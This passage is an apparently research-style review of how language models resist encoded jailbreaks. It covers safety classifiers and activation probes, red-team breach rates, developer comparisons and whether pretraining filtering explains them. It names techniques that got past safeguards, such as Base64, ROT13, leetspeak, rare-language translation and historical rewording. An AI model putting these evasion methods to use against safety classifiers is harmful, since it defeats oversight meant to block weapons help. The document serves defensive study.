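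The result for o3 is more convincing, because it also flagged 99% of the plain harmful requests. Xin and colleagues suggest that its ability to reason helps it recognise harm in any form. This would fit the low success rates of CipherChat on OpenAI's reasoning models, and training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers could have a similar effect. But o3 also differs from the other filters in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. o3 was also slow, taking about 7 seconds per conversation, and its false alarm rate of 14% would annoy many users. The harmless requests were on sensitive topics by design, so the rate on everyday traffic should be lower.

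### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its own classifiers to guard against a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of school-level chemistry and blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote examples of requests and replies that should be allowed and ones that should be blocked. The team translated and rephrased these examples, applied known jailbreaks to them, and had a language model invent further attacks.

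They used this data to fine-tune two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the reply. As the model writes, the reply classifier estimates at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Training starts with the classifier's estimate at the current token and gradually switches to its highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where a single high estimate ends the reply.

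Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, and about 183 took part, for an estimated total of at least 3,000 hours. To earn the full reward, a single attack had to extract answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack did, but the system was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot.

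Sharma and colleagues then replayed a random tenth of these prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against the model with no safety training, 14% against the model with ordinary safety training, 2% when they added the prompt classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. This comparison may understate the effect of safety training. The success rate was low even without it, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions, and a model has less reason to refuse a less harmful question.

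A later version, which covered chemical weapons, had much smaller drawbacks. The team tested it on jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

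The 95% may be slightly optimistic, because Sharma and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same collection of jailbreaks. The full collection included ciphers and translations among many other techniques, but they don't give a separate rate for encoded prompts. Participants in the earlier trial also tried encodings, though the two approaches that worked best there did not depend on them.

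In these experiments, classifiers trained on data with more transformations generally caught more attacks at the same false alarm rate. The benefit extended beyond the transformations in the training data, since some of the test attacks used others. Larger classifiers were also better at detecting unfamiliar attacks in prompts.

Training the chat model itself worked less well. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models to stop giving harmful answers to attacks that had succeeded. The improvement did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from prose to code. The mismatched generalisation account describes this weakness, and the result suggests that a few encoded examples in safety training might not protect a model against other encodings.

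*Constitutional Classifiers* mentions pretraining filters only briefly, as a separate, less flexible method. A developer can change the constitution and retrain a classifier when a new danger appears, but changing a pretraining filter means pretraining the model again.

### A cheaper version in 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three changes. They replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier checks only suspicious conversations. Finally, they replaced that first classifier with a probe on the chat model's activations.

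In each trial, red teamers tried to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. The table shows the number of serious breaches, which are attacks that got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious breaches | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
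| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and the final system refuses only one request in 2,000, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average. If breaches occurred independently, the chance of seeing one or none would be

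e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

so luck could plausibly explain the lower count. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between trials. No participant found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at half the detail. The same was true of the two-stage system without a probe, but specialists outside the reward programme later found such attacks on it with considerable effort.

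Most of the final saving comes from the probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that the chat model already computes at every layer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Training the probe was difficult because each label applied to a whole conversation, while the probe had to give a score at every token. A harmful reply often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as safe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the penalty at position t by

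exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(zₛ) over all positions s)

where z is the averaged score and a higher score means more suspicion of harm. Positions with low scores then count for very little, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm counts for a great deal, as it should in a system that stops a reply at the first alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded conversations from red teaming, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific questions, though. The two also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system then decides using

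0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe of this kind could be especially useful against encoded prompts, because it works on activations from a model that may already have decoded the message. Cunningham and colleagues do not report results by encoding, so it is uncertain whether this helps in practice.

There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on a small filter that sees only the prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on fast filters, similar to Fairoze and colleagues' limit, under a cryptographic assumption and for specially constructed models. The result does not show how well filters work on ordinary models or cover probes that use the model's own computation.

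Both generations of Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects, so they should have little effect on a general test set such as AdvBench, where many requests concern other harms. But on questions about chemical weapons, the same Claude model could look weak or very robust depending on whether the classifiers were switched on. A comparison of two companies' chatbots could therefore rank them differently depending on the subject, even if both companies had filtered their pretraining data in the same way.

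## Comparisons between developers' models

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found wide gaps in how well different companies' models resist jailbreaks. Most of these tests combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how large the gaps are for encoded prompts. The companies also disclose little about their filtering, which makes it even harder to attribute the gaps to pretraining data.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

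In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, using 60 questions on subjects that its policies prohibit. It sent each question in about 20 variations, which included encodings, translations and distracting instructions. An automatic grader gave each reply a "badness" score, and OpenAI reported the average of

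1 − badness

over the 10% of attempts that did the most harm.

The four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models) resisted most attacks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before answering, did clearly worse. The main divide in this test was therefore between reasoning and non-reasoning models, rather than between OpenAI and Anthropic. A difference between the two companies' pretraining filters can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which are both OpenAI models, unless OpenAI also changed its filters from one model to the next.

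The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI checked many of the errors by hand and attributed most of the difference to the grader. Claude gave polite redirections more often, and the grader sometimes marked these as harmful answers.

OpenAI describes the results for encodings only in words. Base64, ROT13, leetspeak and other light disguises had "scattered hits" on the Claude models. o3's few failures were mostly on Base64-style prompts, with some on translations into less common languages and some on combined attacks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were susceptible to light encodings. The most effective attack on the Claude models reworded the request as a question about the past, without any encoding.

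The score covers only the most harmful attempts, so it can depend on different attacks for different models. Here it probably compares, at least in part, o3's handling of Base64 with Claude's handling of historical questions. The models could rank differently on Base64 alone.

OpenAI also found that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests translated into Guarani, a South American language, apparently because they didn't understand them. This would have counted as robustness in a score for translated requests.

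The pilot evaluation exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI comes closer to comparing the models themselves than most tests of commercial products do, because both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for Anthropic's half of the exercise. But the companies left other safeguards in place, and OpenAI warns that it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's and was not aiming for an exact comparison.

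### American and Chinese models

The largest reported gaps are between American and Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models answered 8%.

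Earlier that year, the technology company Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 HarmBench requests. SecurityWeek reports that the program succeeded every time against DeepSeek's model, 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1, and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation (in which a model learns from another model's outputs), might have weakened its safeguards. Cisco did not list data filtering, but it was guessing at the cause from outside DeepSeek.

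The way CAISI ran the models may explain part of the 2025 gap. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' online services. CAISI could have done this only with models whose weights are public, which include DeepSeek's but not GPT-5 or Opus 4. A hosted model may have several guards, but a model run locally has none unless the tester adds one.

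One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has public weights. If the 8% is an average over all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. That would be far below 94%, so guards probably don't explain the whole gap. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but it also trained the model to refuse jailbreaks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect either.

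CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the developers' guards on, including any classifiers for particular subjects. CAISI tested the Chinese models with no added guard, because that is how people would run them on their own machines. This method is sensible for measuring what each product will do for a user, but poor for finding out which developer trained the more robust model.

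CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious cyber requests and, for each model, used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It was less strict on biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones. The American models' guards could account for much of their lead on biology, since developers have built guards specifically for that subject.

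CAISI measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with these guards off. Running the jailbreak tests on the same versions would have shown how much of the gap remained without the guards.

The comparison among Chinese models is more informative because CAISI ran them all without guards. GLM-5.2 seemed more robust than the others. Consistent with this, an earlier GLM model did much better than DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi in the CipherChat tests by Xu and colleagues.

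The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a three-year-old jailbreak, which tells the model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6. None of these results gives a separate rate for encoded prompts, but they show that "Chinese models" is too broad a category to represent any single approach to training data.

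### What the UK institute credits for the gaps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of many leading systems and found a way past all of them, but the effort required varied widely. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), an expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on a wide range of biological requests to one system, and more than 7 hours to find one for another system released six months later.

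The institute attributes such gaps mainly to how much effort each company put into building, testing and deploying defences. It credits progress to safety training, real-time monitoring and the quick repair of known weaknesses. The institute has worked with the companies on their safeguards, which gives its view some credibility. But it doesn't name the systems it compares, so outsiders can't check the explanation against what those companies did.

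General capability explains little of the variation in robustness. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). More capable models may even be easier to attack if they can decode prompts that a weaker monitor can't.

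The institute also reports that the forbidden information its attacks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. If a company had protected its model by filtering this information out of the training data, a successful jailbreak should have produced noticeably worse answers. The similar accuracy therefore suggests that the companies did not rely on filtering, unless the unprotected models had been through the same filter, which the institute does not specify.

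The institute mentions filtering as a possible defence for open-weight models, but describes the evidence as early and says it is unclear how targeted and effective the technique can be. The institute took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study, so it was familiar with the case for filtering, but it did not list filtering among the causes of the gaps it measured.

### What developers disclose about filtering

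Developers usually describe their filtering in a sentence or two. The table uses OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and a companion paper on gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For the Claude models, it uses Anthropic's Claude 4 system card and the summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The entry for Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 comes from a short description by Chen and colleagues. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

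| Model | What the source says about pretraining data | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Classifiers removed child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN information | Toxicity and knowledge filtering |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters and cut several biology datasets by about half | Mainly knowledge filtering |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | "Several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removal of duplicates and classification | Unclear |
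| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Nearly the same wording | Unclear |
| PaLM 2 | Special markers added to training text, to control what the model writes later | Labelling, not removal |

These statements are too vague to use for ranking the companies. "Classification" in the Claude entries could mean a filter for weapons information or an ordinary filter for badly written text. OpenAI is more specific about subjects, but its list doesn't show what share of documents was removed or missed.

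Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman (2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). She attributes their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI says that most of its effective testing and safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. It describes filtering as an additional layer of defence.

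### Why Anthropic preferred classifiers

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not relied on filtering pretraining data to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that filtering is attractive, because a model that knew little about a dangerous subject would be of little help to an attacker, even one who jailbroke it or stole its weights.

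Wei gave three reasons against it:

- Removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do.
- Broader filtering had mixed results. Better results would probably have required removing a great deal of ordinary biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists.
- Models increasingly use tools to look things up, so what they learned in pretraining matters less. Anthropic tried filtering this material too, but did not find it reassuring enough.

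He concluded that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect well against misuse and are easier to update against new attacks. He added that filtering might be worthwhile against other threats.

Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it gave too little evidence to change anyone's mind. He wanted to know how much harmless knowledge Anthropic's filters had removed along with the dangerous knowledge, and whether they used a simple keyword list or several stages of checking. He also asked whether Anthropic's tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether the company had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

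O'Brien also asked what had replaced the deleted documents. In his own project, filling the gap with more general biology had repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic didn't do this, it may have overestimated how much filtering has to damage that knowledge.

O'Brien suggested that a developer could address the conflict with science by training two versions of a model. Most people would use the filtered one. The developer would train the other further on the deleted material and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. He also pointed out that the argument for classifiers doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their users can leave the classifiers out.

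Wei and O'Brien disagree less than it may seem, because filtering could be worthwhile for the models O'Brien tested and a poor choice for those Wei discussed. Wei was writing about very capable models that have search tools and run on a company's own servers. O'Brien tested models with about 7 billion parameters for use without the protection of a company's servers.

Wei's account is also the most direct evidence on whether filtering explains the robustness of Anthropic's models. If the company judged that filtering had done too little and relied on classifiers instead, outsiders have little reason to attribute a Claude product's refusal of an encoded request about chemical weapons to filtering. However, the account is an informal statement by an employee, includes no figures, and concerns what models know more than whether they comply.

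Another participant in the discussion claimed that Anthropic had applied some CBRN filtering to Claude Opus 4, but could not show that this kept the model below the danger level at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. If so, Opus 4 had both filtering and stronger safeguards, so a test of the finished product couldn't separate their effects.

### Do the gaps match the filtering?

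GPT-4o is the best-documented counterexample to the idea that filtering pretraining data makes a model resist encoded prompts. OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's pretraining data, but the model still answered up to 78% of requests in the cipher tests by Handa and colleagues.

GPT-4o is a limited counterexample because those tests used general collections of harmful requests, most of which are not about CBRN weapons. OpenAI's filter also covered hateful content and violence, which overlap more with the tests. GPT-4o shows that a developer can filter for several kinds of harm and still produce a model that is easy to attack with enciphered prompts. The tests don't show how the model would do on encoded questions about biology, or whether it would have done worse without the filter.

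A comparison between GPT-4o and gpt-oss would be more useful than most comparisons between companies. The two share CBRN filters, and OpenAI says that gpt-oss's tokeniser only adds chat-format tokens to GPT-4o's, so both should split an encoded sentence into the same tokens. But gpt-oss had newer safety training. If gpt-oss resisted encoded questions about weapons much better than GPT-4o when neither had a guard, and both could read the encodings equally well, the shared filters couldn't explain the difference. The newer safety training could, but so could differences in size, reasoning or the rest of the training data.

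Even a perfect match between filtering and robustness would be weak evidence with so few developers. Suppose someone ranked n companies by how strictly they filter and again by how well their models resist encoded prompts. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that they would agree exactly is

1 / n!

which is 1 in 6 for three companies and 1 in 24 for four. Adding more models from each company wouldn't help much, because models from the same company tend to share their data sources, safety training and guards.

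### A guard that looks like a filter

Companies that care more about safety may filter pretraining data more strictly and also take more of other safety measures. The invented example below shows how this could mislead a tester. Four companies' models each receive 100 encoded harmful requests. If a company uses a guard, the guard blocks 90% of the requests that the model would otherwise answer.

| Company | Filter | Guard | Requests the model would answer | Requests the product answers |
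|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict | Yes | 40 | 4 |
| B | Strict | Yes | 50 | 5 |
| C | Light | No | 42 | 42 |
| D | Light | No | 48 | 48 |

The models themselves answer 45 requests on average, whether their products have strict or light filters, so pretraining data filtering has no effect. A tester who sees only the products would find that those with strict filters answer 4.5 requests on average and those with light filters answer 45, which would make data filtering seem to cut the rate by 90%.

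No statistical adjustment of the product scores could separate the filter's effect from the guard's, because every company with a strict filter also has a guard. The tester could separate them by testing a company E that filtered strictly but had no guard. Its product would answer about 45 requests, and the filter would no longer look like the cause. Testing A and B with their guards off would lead to the same conclusion.

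Safety filters outside the models could also affect test results. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* tested GPT-5 through an online service that blocks some biology and weapons prompts before they reach the model. It tested the Gemini models with Google's own safety filters and ran Llama 3 8B locally without any. GPT-5 answered more requests when they were written as mathematical problems than in plain English. This could be because its safety training doesn't carry over to mathematics, or because the service's filter can't recognise the disguised requests.

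### Other differences to rule out

Guards are only one of several differences between products. The table gives a way to check for each or remove it.

| Difference | How it can create a gap | How to check or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Only one developer trained its model to refuse encoded requests | Give both models the same safety training |
| Content guard | The guard blocks requests the model would answer | Test with guards on and off |
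| Decoding ability | One model can't read the encoding | Ask both to decode harmless sentences |
| Reasoning | Extra steps can improve both decoding and refusal | Switch reasoning on and off in the same model |
| Refusal policy | One developer allows what the other forbids | Use only requests that both forbid |
| Access | An app may include instructions and guards that the programming interface (API) lacks | Reach every model by the same route |

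Differences in refusal policy can affect comparisons between developers' models. OpenAI chose its 60 questions from areas that its own policies prohibit, and Anthropic may not prohibit all the same things. Both Claude models answered a few of the questions even without a jailbreak, which OpenAI took as a sign of possible gaps in policy. A comparison of encoded prompts should exclude such questions or use each model's rate of answering the plain-English questions as a baseline.

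The effect of reasoning also varies with the test. In another part of OpenAI's exercise, the models had to act as a maths tutor and not reveal the answer, while the user tried to persuade them to. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. The attacks used ordinary arguments and no encoding, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reasoning model will always be more robust.

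### A comparison that would isolate filtering

Researchers could isolate the effect of filtering by training the models themselves. They would make a filtered copy of one corpus, replacing the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects so that both versions were the same size. They would then give every model the same tokeniser, the same safety training and no guard.

The researchers would first ask each model to decode harmless sentences, and would keep only the encodings that all the models decode well. They would then send the same harmful requests in plain English and in those encodings, and score compliance separately from the correctness of the answers.

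The effect of filtering on resistance to encoding is a difference between two differences:

(E_filtered − P_filtered) − (E_unfiltered − P_unfiltered)

where E is the share of encoded requests that a model complies with and P is the share in plain English. Suppose the unfiltered models go from 2% in plain English to 40% in code. If the filtered models go from 2% to 10%, the effect is 8 − 38 = −30 points, and filtering protects strongly against encoding. If they go from 2% to 39%, the effect is −1 point, and the explanation for the gaps must lie elsewhere.

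Each corpus would need several pretraining runs, because Chang and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change how easily a model is jailbroken. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the result varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs per corpus, the standard error of the comparison is

5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4.1 points

and the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way. Ten runs per corpus would narrow this to about 5 points. Three would therefore be enough to find out whether filtering can produce a gap of 50 points, like some of those between commercial models, but not a gap of 5.

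A well-funded laboratory could afford the experiment. A participant in the discussion of Wei's account estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Three runs on each of two corpora would therefore cost about $120,000, and ten on each about $400,000, not counting the safety training and tests. A test with Base64 would probably need larger, more expensive models. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with model size but lacked the computing power.

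The researchers could also give each pretrained model two kinds of safety training, one with encoded examples and one without. Safety training costs far less than pretraining, so this would add little to the total cost. They could then measure the effects of the filter and the encoded examples on the same scale and in the same models, which no comparison between companies' products can do.
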